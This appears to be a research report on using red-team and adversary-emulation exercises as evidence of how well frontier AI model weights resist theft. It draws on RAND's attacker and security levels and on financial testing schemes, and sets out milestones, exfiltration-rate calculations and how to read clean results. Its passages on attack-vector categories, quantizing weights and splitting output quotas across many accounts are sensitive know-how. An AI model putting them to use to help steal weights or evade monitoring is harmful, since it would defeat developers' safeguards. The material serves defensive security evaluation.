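# Red-team and adversary-emulation results as indicators of how well AI model weights resist theft

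## Weight theft and the tests meant to reveal it

Developers of the most capable AI models employ or hire testers to try to break into the developers' systems and reach the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The testers work within agreed limits and report how far they got. The developer uses the report first to fix the weaknesses they found, but a board or regulator might also want to use it as evidence of how well the weights would resist a real thief.

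### What a thief gains

Most people use a leading model by sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, close an account, and correct a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this to someone who runs a copy on their own machines. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how people who have a model's weights can retrain it to undo its safety training, tune it for harmful work, or remove the code that blocks such work. This description is of "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately. According to the report, stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially with none of the mitigations, because a thief does not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company.

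The economics also favour theft. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens (fragments of words) from a finished model cost less than half a cent. Both models are now old, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures. Recreating the weights would require the training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements that went into them, whereas a thief needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which might be worked out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

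How much a rival developer or state would gain is harder to say. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in 2026, warns that a theft could wipe out "potentially years of technological advantage". That looks high for a model already on the market, because Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. An unreleased model could be worth more.

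A company can change a stolen password, but it has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights. When weights have been published, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take them down. Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual users, but anyone who has already stored the files keeps them. Takedowns cannot reach a thief's private copy, because it is not on a hosting site, so protection depends almost entirely on preventing the theft.

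The distinction between using a model and stealing it is not always clear. RAND counts model extraction and model distillation among the routes to theft, though neither requires a break-in. In extraction, an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from the model's answers. In distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate those answers, which does not produce a copy of the original.

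### Penetration tests, red teams and "AI red-teaming"

Security practitioners use several names for authorised attacks, not always consistently. The differences between these attacks affect what anyone can infer about theft from a result.

A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to find and exploit flaws in a defined set of systems, usually over days or weeks, and it produces a list of the flaws found. If the test covers only the service that stores the weights, a good result is little evidence about the security of an employee's laptop that an intruder could use to reach that service.

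In a *red-team exercise*, authorised testers attack an organisation to achieve a set objective, such as copying a particular file. They may exploit a weak password, a badly configured server and a trusting employee in combination, much as an intruder would. The defenders usually get no warning, so the exercise also tests whether they notice the attack.

*Adversary emulation* is narrower still, because the testers copy the known methods of a particular attacker or class of attacker. Financial regulators have a formal version, the *threat-led test*, which is based on intelligence about who would attack the firm being tested.

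In a *purple-team exercise*, attackers and defenders work together. The attackers try a technique, the defenders check whether their monitoring caught it, and both adjust and try again. This improves detection efficiently, but it is a poor test of whether a surprise attack would succeed, because the defenders know the attack is coming.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats adversary emulation as the defining feature of all red-teaming. This report keeps the two terms separate because testers who take the quickest route may reach the weights without behaving like any attacker the developer worries about, and testers who faithfully imitate a criminal gang may fail where a foreign intelligence service would succeed.

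AI red-teaming probes a model's outputs, typically with prompts meant to draw out an answer the model should refuse. Sinha and colleagues use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams to show how little AI red-teaming overlaps with cyber red-teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning a network or analysing it for vulnerabilities. A developer's announcement that it has "red-teamed" a new model therefore usually gives readers no information about whether someone could steal its weights.

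Sinha and colleagues want AI and cybersecurity red teams to merge because attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is a model or ordinary software. They also present the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from software and that borrowed procedures would hold back a young field. For weight theft, the case for some merging is fairly strong. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes prompts that make the software around a model run an attacker's commands, and a test that treated the model as just a stored file would miss them. But getting a model to give bad advice does not bring an attacker closer to copying it.

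### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Calling weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. In 2024, RAND proposed five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, to describe attackers, and five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, to describe the defences that should stop them.

| Attackers | Kind of operation | Examples | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; more experienced hackers firing at random | SL1 can likely stop them |
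| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic, with moderate effort | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most |
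| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A handful of operations | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

The attacker levels classify operations, so one organisation can appear at more than one level. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

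OC3 is an awkward category because it includes both an employee with legitimate access and an outside criminal gang. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The measures overlap only in part, so SL3 calls for both sets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an OC3 criminal group as about ten people with about $1 million, which the paper describes as only loosely based on RAND's definition.

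RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It also asks for outside testing from SL2 upwards. In 2024 it considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND also compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might get at the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What it covers, in general terms |
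|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, from long-known ones to flaws the vendor has not discovered |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, guessing or finding passwords, widening access already gained |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weaknesses or hidden backdoors in the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Configuration errors, less secure copies of the data, alternative ways to log in |
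| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, extraction and distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, signals that equipment gives off, reaching isolated networks |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | From planted devices to armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised suppliers, equipment or third-party code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

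An attack vector made the list if there was evidence of its successful use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. Some of the vectors are realistic only for states. Strong security in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer may guard the main copy of its weights well and still lose them from a forgotten second copy, and a test that examines only the main copy would miss that weakness.

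These scales organise expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. Over several rounds and in workshops, it combined their views with published material on attacks and defences. RAND describes its feasibility scores for the 38 vectors as a conceptual "center of mass", not a calculated average. It also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, so the scores don't give the odds of a theft from a well-defended laboratory.

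The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Opinions on what attackers can do likewise converged for OC1 to OC3 and varied widely above that. Most specialists would therefore understand a company's claim to meet SL3 in roughly the same way, but they might not agree on what would make a claim to meet SL4 true.

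### Why a test result looks like a risk indicator

A *key risk indicator* is a measure that managers receive regularly because changes in it signal changes in exposure to a risk. A bank, for example, can track card fraud by counting fraudulent payments each week. The equivalent measure for model weights, the number of thefts, is almost useless.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that ranked among the best of its day, citing press reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both counts are very small, and they are compatible if a leak differs from a theft, since weights can get out without anyone breaking in.

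A case from October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, comes closer. The Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) states that the company discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and at first reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, the company revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims Journal, 2026). 林 specifies that the "incomplete models" were incomplete model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second intrusion on 24 October, in which attackers reached development machines through an outside cloud provider.

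Fireworks is a hosting company and the models belonged to its customers, so this is not the theft of a finished frontier model. Access to the files also does not prove that anyone copied them in usable form. The attackers may not have been after the weights. Greig describes the group behind the first breach as financially motivated, and 林 links the affair to a trade in stolen access to language models. But the company took about a month to learn that its first account was wrong, even with outside investigators at work, and a count of known thefts would have stayed at zero throughout.

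The number of reported thefts could stay at zero for much longer against a stronger attacker. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. An absence of reported thefts is therefore what one would expect with either good defences or skilled thieves.

Test results have several advantages over the theft count. A developer can produce them every year or every quarter, whether or not a theft has occurred. They cover the defences working together, including the people who watch the alarms, whereas a checklist of SL3 measures records only that the measures exist. They also provide evidence on a subject where the best-informed people disagree. Finally, they are easy to summarise for a board, which can be told whether the testers reached the weights and, if so, how long they took.

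Each of those facts concerns particular testers, working under particular limits on systems as they stood at the time. A board has to manage the risk from other people, who accept no such limits and may attack a year later. What can the board, or an outsider who sees only the headline, justifiably conclude about those attackers from a test result?

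## How an exercise aimed at model weights is run

Before a test begins, the testers and the developer have to agree which attacker to imitate, what to target, what is off limits and when to stop. Finance has some of the most detailed public rules for this, because UK regulators have overseen threat-led tests since 2014 and European regulators followed. The rules bind only financial firms, but AI developers can use most of the same steps. RAND adds testing requirements written specifically for model weights.

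### The template from finance

The United Kingdom's scheme is called CBEST, and the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out its current rules. The EU equivalent is TIBER-EU, which national authorities can choose to adopt. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes it, and the latest version is the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), makes threat-led tests compulsory for some firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements, which follow TIBER-EU closely. Under DORA, significant institutions must run a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

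| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in the firm knows | A small control group | A small control team | A small control team; others only for strong reasons and with the regulator's agreement |
| Length of the attack | About 14 weeks, as a guide | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Frequency | At the regulator's or the firm's request, or after an incident | Every three years as the norm | At least every three years for significant institutions |
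| Who attacks | An accredited outside company | Outside testers, with staff testers only in exceptional cases | Outside testers at least every third test |

The attack is only part of an exercise. The Bank of England says the average CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months, and preparation for a TIBER-EU test can take up to six months before anyone gathers intelligence. CBEST documents call the attack "penetration testing", but it is adversary emulation in the sense used here because the testers follow scenarios about particular attackers.

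Secrecy is central to all three schemes. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. A control team inside the firm therefore runs the test without telling the defenders. The team includes people at the top of the firm's incident-reporting chain, so they can stop a false alarm before it reaches the police. A test manager from the regulator follows the work, and everyone uses a code name for the firm.

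An AI developer could organise its exercise in much the same way. Its control team would need someone who knows where every copy of the weights is, and someone senior enough to intervene if the defenders respond as they would to a real theft.

### Choosing an attacker and gathering intelligence

In a TIBER-EU test, an outside intelligence company profiles the groups most likely to attack the firm and drafts attack scenarios based on them. The leader of the control team picks at least three. An AI developer could use RAND's OC scale to choose among the scenarios. A test that imitates a criminal group at OC3 and one that imitates a state operation at OC4 may target the same file, but they need different skills, budgets and methods, and their results apply to different risks.

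The intelligence company then studies what the attackers want, how they usually work, and what they could find out about the firm. This might include leaked passwords, exposed software, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, and work details that employees post on social media. An AI developer's job adverts and technical talks might also reveal which cloud providers and software it uses to store and run its models.

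Real attackers can spend months on this research. The European Commission puts the usual intelligence phase at about four weeks, while the Bank of England allows about ten. To make up for the shorter time, the firm gives the intelligence company a technical overview of the target systems and details of recent attacks. The ECB allows this help only if an advanced attacker could have obtained the same information with more time and no legal or ethical limits.

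The Bank of England wants scenarios to describe what is probable, not everything that is theoretically possible. This is harder for an AI developer than for a bank, because banks have a long record of attacks to learn from, while no theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed. Intelligence for a weights exercise therefore has to come mainly from thefts of other valuable files. TIBER-EU partly addresses this by letting one of the three scenarios use methods that nobody has yet seen in a real attack.

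CBEST also requires planners to consider malicious insiders and compromised suppliers in every exercise. Both threats matter for model weights. RAND counts insiders among OC3 attackers, and the second Fireworks AI breach came through a supplier.

### ATT&CK emulation plans

Many testers use ATT&CK to turn intelligence about a group into a list of things to do. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups the methods, called *techniques*, by their purposes, called *tactics*. Getting in, obtaining credentials and moving data out are tactics, and sending a deceptive email to get in is a technique. Every technique has a fixed name and number, so testers, defenders and regulators can be sure they mean the same action.

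An emulation plan applies the catalogue to one group of attackers. Planners collect what investigators have published about the group and match each reported action to a technique. They put the techniques in the order the group tends to use them, then decide how testers can reproduce each one safely. A good plan also lists the traces each action should leave, so defenders can later check whether their monitoring recorded them. MITRE and its partners have published plans for several groups, including APT29, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

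The Bank of England asks the intelligence and testing companies to describe the attack path with ATT&CK or a similar framework. This makes it easier to trace each step of the test back to the intelligence that justified it.

Testers who follow a plan exactly produce results that are easy to compare, but a real attacker who meets an obstacle will try something else. The ECB therefore expects testers to prepare several options for each phase and to combine the techniques of different attackers. RAND drew on ATT&CK to compile its 38 attack vectors but did not organise them by it, because it wanted to focus on the theft of weights. A plan based on ATT&CK would probably need extra steps for a weights exercise, for example to cover the software that loads a model onto the machines that run it. MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, can supply some of them.

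### Objective, rules of engagement and starting position

The control team in a TIBER-EU test sets at least one objective, or "flag", for each system in scope. An objective can concern confidentiality, integrity or availability, and stealing weights is a breach of confidentiality. The testers may enter through any part of the firm's IT and move from there to other systems. This freedom suits a test of weight theft, because an intruder might start on a recruiter's laptop and finish at a storage server.

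The wording of the objective matters a good deal. A developer could ask testers to gain administrator rights on the storage service, or to copy a file from it to a machine outside the company. Testers might gain the rights but fail to copy the file.

The *rules of engagement* are the written limits on what testers may attack, when and by what means. The ECB lists actions that the testers' contracts should forbid, including bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, destroying equipment, deliberately interrupting critical services and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Testers may try to get into a building if the firm formally consents and the law allows it. An AI developer would probably want to add its own rules, such as bans on disrupting a training run or reading customers' conversations.

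Testers can start from the public internet with no access, or with *granted access*, meaning a credential, network position or piece of information that stands in for something a real attacker could obtain. Practitioners call this a leg-up. A TIBER-EU test plan lists the granted access that testers may need and sets deadlines for it. If they have not reached a certain point by then, the control team can hand over the access so that they spend the remaining weeks on later stages. The control team should not give them the objective itself or switch off security controls. It must record any access it grants, because the exercise provides no evidence about the skipped stage.

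Some exercises start the testers inside the network. The Bank of England sees value in imitating insiders with extensive privileges, since defences within a network may be weaker than those at its edge.

### The attack and the reasons to stop it

TIBER-EU divides the attack into three stages: getting in, moving through the firm's systems, and carrying out the objective before leaving. The testers report to the control team and the regulator's test manager at least weekly. They log everything they do, partly so the defenders can later tell the testers' actions from anyone else's.

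The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system, and can suspend it if someone discovers a real intruder. If the testers find a critical flaw, the firm may repair it immediately after consulting the test manager, even if this closes the route the testers were using.

Some objectives are too dangerous to complete. For destructive attacks, the Bank of England lets testers stop once they are in a position to do the damage, though it notes that this has less impact than a full test. Testers can also stop a weight-theft exercise once they are in a position to copy the files, but the exercise then provides no evidence about whether the copying would have worked.

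An exercise can continue after the defenders catch the testers. The control team first looks for a way to do this without revealing the test more widely. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together on the rest of a scenario, for example through "catch-and-release", in which the testers resume their attack after the defenders have detected them. Under TIBER-EU, this joint work counts towards the 12-week minimum. The surprise attack in a 12-week test may therefore have been shorter than 12 weeks, and anyone using the result needs to know how long it lasted.

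### Replay and report

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers deliver their report within four weeks. The defenders write their own account, matching what they noticed against what the testers did.

The two sides then replay the attack step by step. In a weights exercise, this can show why nobody stopped a particular action. The monitoring might have missed it, or someone might have dismissed the alarm, and these problems need different repairs. The ECB also wants the testers to discuss what they could have achieved with more time and resources. A purple-team exercise follows, which the 2025 update made mandatory, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. All of this should happen within ten weeks of the end of the attack. Once the test manager has assessed both reports, the firm has eight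 weeks to deliver a summary and a repair plan.

The testers' report must list the objectives they reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, any access they were given, and any departures from the plan. These details are essential for judging the risk of theft, but a one-line summary for a board can easily omit them. The ECB does not treat tests as pass or fail, and describes them as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

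A firm that pays for a test has an interest in a flattering result. The Bank of England tells testing companies to report a client they suspect of leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning its security staff of the test, or pressing for a positive report. Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can refuse to recognise a test if the firm breaks the rules. An AI developer that commissions an exercise privately has no equivalent supervisor unless it arranges for one.

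### What RAND asks for at each security level

Tests under the financial schemes follow an attacker's whole route through a firm. RAND also wants developers to test individual parts of their defences, and it asks for more at higher security levels.

At SL1, the developer's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review and penetration-test the system before the developer considers it secure. The developer also runs a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

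SL3 is a much larger step. The security team tests continuously, paying special attention to the interface through which people and programs use the weights. Testers also try to get into the buildings. The developer also hires an elite outside team and gives it enough money for complicated attacks. RAND wants a team that can imitate the attacker of concern, and expects it to have a record of finding and exploiting flaws. The team receives the system's design and source code, employee credentials to act as an insider, and any other access that would help it test more of the system.

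Giving outsiders this much access is risky but not unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, notes that companies routinely share sensitive information with penetration testers under controlled terms.

Under RAND's standard for success, each of the two independent layers at SL3 should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of either one as a failure of the system's security. If a team breaks through one layer but not the other, the developer could report a *clean result*, meaning that the testers did not reach their objective, even though the system failed by RAND's standard.

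At SL4, the outside team must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND adds two kinds of test that concentrate on the way out:

- For automated attempts, the developer places software inside the protected environment that holds the weights. The software continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. Some practitioners call this "blue-dye testing".
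- For manual attempts, a team starts at the server or secure environment where the weights are stored and looks for creative ways to get information out. The developer then closes the routes the team finds.

The automated test can run continuously, so it may reveal a new gap soon after a change to the network. But it covers only the channels its designers thought of, which is a good reason to have people search as well. Neither test provides evidence about how hard it would be to reach the server.

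At SL5, RAND asks for a dedicated team of top specialists to search for undiscovered flaws in the systems around the weights. It compares the team to Google's Project Zero, which does this for widely used software. This work is closer to research than to an exercise. It addresses a weakness of time-limited tests, since 12 weeks may be too short to discover a new flaw and build an attack around it.

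RAND is less specific than the financial regulators about timing. Its entries on outside red teams give no minimum length for an attack and no maximum interval between attacks. A developer could therefore use RAND's requirements for the testers' access and the financial rules for the length and secrecy of the exercise.

### Milestones on the way to theft

"The testers reached the weights" could mean that they logged in to a storage server or that they took a working copy of the model. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by recording *milestones*, which are defined steps toward theft.

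| Milestone | What the testers have done | What may still prevent a theft |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | Logged in to one of the developer's systems or run their own code on it | The system may have no connection to the weights |
| Wider privileges | Gained rights beyond those they started with | Weight storage may use separate permissions |
| Contact with weight storage | Connected to a system that holds the weights and found the files | Encryption may make the files unreadable |
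| Reading decrypted weights | Obtained the actual numbers | Limits on outgoing data may make copying too slow |
| Copying them out | Moved a usable copy to a machine the developer does not control | Defenders may notice and interrupt the transfer |
| Doing so undetected | Completed the copy before the defenders noticed | Nothing on the developer's side |

An intruder who reaches the stored weights may still be unable to read them, depending on the defences. From SL2, RAND wants developers to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a separate management system, so that an intruder who has only the files can't read them. From SL3, even authorised staff should not be able to read the weights directly, and should work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds *confidential computing*, in which special hardware decrypts the weights inside a protected area and releases only the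 model's answers. In 2024, RAND described this technology as not yet ready for production.

An attacker can reach the milestones in a different order or skip some. One could copy the encrypted files first and steal the key later, and an insider might start with access to the storage system and never need to break in. Recording each milestone separately, with the time the testers reached it and any granted access they used, is therefore better than reporting only the furthest one.

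For each milestone, the report should also state when the defenders noticed and when they acted. An alarm at first entry may give them weeks to respond, but they can't prevent the theft once the copy has left.

### Proving success without moving the weights

Testers should not normally copy the real weights out, even to prove they can. The copy would sit on the testers' machines, where someone else might steal it. Copying the weights would also conflict with RAND's rules for SL3, which require several people, including a senior executive, to approve every authorised copy of the full weights.

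A marker file is the simplest substitute. The control team creates a small file with random contents and puts it beside the weights, with the same encryption and access permissions. If the testers can report contents that match the control team's record, they have shown that they could read files in that location. The marker file is only a few kilobytes, so this does not show whether anyone would notice a transfer millions of times larger.

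To test the transfer, the control team can prepare a dummy file with the size and format of real weights but filled with meaningless numbers. The testers copy it to a machine they control, and the control team compares a digital fingerprint of the copy with that of the original. If copying the whole file would disrupt the network, the testers can copy part of it and estimate the time for the rest. This estimate assumes that the defenders would not have reacted to the rest of the transfer.

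Both substitutes work only if the developer protects them exactly as it protects the weights. Dummy data on an ordinary server would be easier to steal than the model. Monitoring software might recognise the real files by name and ignore the dummy, which would make the defences look worse than they are. If the real weights exist mainly in the memory of machines running the model, a file in storage is a poor substitute for them.

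Decoys can also mislead testers. At SL3, RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee can access, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the copy. Many experts RAND consulted think such traps are ineffective. Testers who find a decoy may believe they have succeeded when they have alerted the defenders, so the control team needs to know where the decoys are and keep them separate from the marker files.

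### How long the copying takes

Frontier models are very large files, which makes them harder to steal than a password or a short document. RAND noted in 2024 that some models were already 1 terabyte or larger. It also warned developers against relying on the full size, because a thief could shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely, and it would still work reasonably well.

Suppose a 1 TB model uses 16 bits for each weight. It then has about 500 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up a quarter of the space, or about 250 gigabytes (GB). The time needed to move this much data depends entirely on the way out:

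| Way out | Maximum rate | Time to copy 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with no special limit | 100 megabytes per second | About 42 minutes |
| Server with RAND's suggested output limit | 400 kilobytes per hour | About 71 years |
| One researcher's account with a monthly quota | 1 GB per month | About 21 years |
| Fifty such accounts together | 50 GB per month | 5 months |

The rate of 100 megabytes per second is an assumed speed for an ordinary fast connection. The other figures come from RAND's illustrations of how a developer at SL3 could let researchers run their own code on the weights while limiting what comes out. At 100 megabytes per second, a single connection transfers 250 GB (250,000 megabytes) in 2,500 seconds. At 400 kilobytes per hour, the same transfer takes 625,000 hours.

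The quota looks safe for one account but much less so for 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take the reduced model in five months if nobody noticed that every account was using its full quota. Together, the accounts could output 600 GB a year, while RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, or 10 GB for this model. A developer that uses quotas would therefore also need a much lower limit on all the accounts combined.

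The estimates could also be too generous to the defenders. Many large models consist of specialised parts that do not all work at once, and RAND thinks a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from as little as 25 percent of the weights. A quarter of the reduced model is about 63 GB, which 50 accounts could move in roughly five or six weeks. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size.

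Encryption helps the defenders because an intruder must decrypt the weights before reducing them to 4 bits. Someone who has the encrypted files but not the key must copy the whole terabyte, which would take nearly three hours on the fast connection and 20 months through the 50 accounts.

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. At SL4, RAND nevertheless wants hardware to limit every continuous connection out of the protected environment, and suggests a total of 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, copying out the 250 GB would take five years. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so RAND also calls for guards, inspections and bans on personal devices.

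These times also limit what an exercise can demonstrate. In a 12-week attack, testers using all 50 accounts could move only a little over half of the reduced model, and testers behind the 400-kilobyte limit would get less than 1 GB. They would have to measure the transfer rate, check whether anyone noticed, and calculate how long a complete theft would take. So if testers reach the storage system, the developer still has to establish whether they could read the weights, how fast they could send them out, and how long they could continue before someone stopped them. The same access might allow a complete theft in 42 minutes over an unrestricted connection but never allow one by that route behind a strict, well-enforced limit.

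## What can be measured, and what a clean result proves

Testers who attack a developer's systems can record how far they got, how long each milestone took, how much work they did, how many routes succeeded, how much granted access they used and when the defenders noticed. All six measures can change for reasons unrelated to the security of the weights. A clean result is harder to interpret, because testers can fail for many reasons besides good defences.

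### What the testers can record

The *furthest milestone* testers reach is the easiest measure to explain to a board. Testers who read decrypted weights clearly got further than testers who only found the files. But the milestones are not evenly spaced. Gaining wider privileges might take an hour and reading decrypted weights three months, so an average milestone across several exercises means very little. The rules of engagement can also cap the result, for example by requiring testers to stop before they copy anything.

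*Time to each milestone* shows in more detail where the defences slow an attacker down. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) represents attacks as a "compromise graph", in which each node is a stage of a possible attack. A developer can draw a similar graph with milestones as the nodes and label each step between them with the time it takes.

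Calendar time is a poor guide to difficulty because it includes weekends and days spent waiting for an employee to open an email. Testers with a 12-week deadline may also work faster than a real intruder, who might go slowly to avoid notice. A single measured time is weak evidence too. If testers had the same chance of success every day and reached the weights on day nine, the 95 percent confidence interval for such a team's average time would run from about two and a half days to nearly a year.

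*Tester effort*, usually measured in person-days, corrects for the size of the team. Four testers working five days a week for 12 weeks put in 240 person-days. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues argued that effort should play the role in security that time plays in reliability engineering, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a deliberate breach. Their idea of effort went well beyond labour to include money, elapsed time, the attacker's experience and ability, and anything the attacker learned by practising on a different system. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008) similarly includes "attack-based" metrics for the capabilities and commitment that an attack requires.

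Person-days measure only labour. A novice's day counts the same as a specialist's, and person-days can't represent a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. Doubling the team also doesn't necessarily double what it finds. Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, examined Lockheed Martin tests of US defence systems with 3 to 20 testers each and found no correlation between the number of testers and the number of findings, though differences in the systems' size and complexity may have hidden a correlation.

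The *number of separate successful paths* matters because a developer who closes one path may leave others open. According to Sandia, a defender can be sure that an objective is out of reach only with proof that no path from the starting point leads to it. Two routes that depend on the same stolen password are arguably one path, since a single repair would block both. Testers have little reason to look for a second path once the first has worked, so a count of one may mean either that there was only one path or that they stopped looking.

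The *amount of granted access* shows how much of the route to the weights the testers did not have to find themselves. It is hard to total, because one administrator's credential can be worth more than ten ordinary logins. If testers start with an employee's login and reach the weights, an outsider would still have to obtain that login. A clean result is stronger, though, if the testers failed despite having the login. Google DeepMind deliberately uses this effect when it tests safeguards against misuse of its models. Its red team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).

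The *stage at which defenders noticed* is the only one of the six that directly measures the people watching the alarms. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* describes two relevant measures. Time to detection runs from the testers' action to an alert that someone can act on. Time to containment runs from that alert until the testers can do nothing further. A developer can compare both with the time needed to copy the weights. If an intruder could copy a reduced model in 42 minutes, containing the attack two hours after copying begins would be too late.

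Early detection can also be misleading. Testers in a hurry are easier to notice than patient intruders, and monitoring software may detect the testers' standard tools but miss an intelligence agency's private ones.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

If testers reach the weights, they have shown that the part of the path they followed was open. Critics can still question whether the access granted to the testers was realistic, or whether defenders would have interrupted the copying. If testers do not reach the weights, there may have been no path, or there may have been one that they missed, were not allowed to use, or would have found a week later.

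*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes an inherent asymmetry in computer security: observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a comparison with Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which theories improve as people find counterexamples. On this view, a claim that the weights are secure can survive many tests without being proven. A writer for Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, made the same point less formally by calling the penetration test a "badness-ometer".

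Clean results are still useful despite this asymmetry. A board rarely needs proof that theft is impossible, only a sense of whether it is likely enough to justify spending more or delaying a model, and a failed attack by capable people is some evidence about that. Littlewood and colleagues favoured treating security in terms of probability, understood as a person's degree of belief. They pointed out that an owner and an attacker can reasonably hold different beliefs about the same system because they have different information.

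A clean result can't support the same confidence about every attacker. Shah and colleagues describe as naive the argument that if a developer's own staff can't cause harm with a model, outsiders can't either. They note that outsiders may try harder. They were writing about misuse, but the same problem applies to theft. A clean result limits the estimated risk from attackers who resemble the testers in skill, effort, tools and permitted methods, but any conclusion about stronger attackers needs a further argument.

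### Clean results as unfinished times

If testers fail to reach the weights in a 60-day exercise, they would have needed more than 60 days, and might never have reached them. Statisticians call such a time *censored*, meaning that observation ended before the event occurred. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends before some of the patients have died. They know that those patients survived at least until the end of the study, but not how much longer they will live.

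Leaving these times out makes the defences look worse than they are. Suppose a developer runs four 60-day exercises. Testers reach the weights on day 9 in one and day 30 in another, and the other two are clean. The average of the two successful times is 19.5 days. Counting the clean exercises as if the testers had succeeded on day 60 raises the average to about 40 days, which is still too low. If the chance of success is the same every day, the usual method is to divide the total days of testing by the number of successes. That gives (9 + 30 + 60 + 60) ÷ 2, or about 80 days per success.

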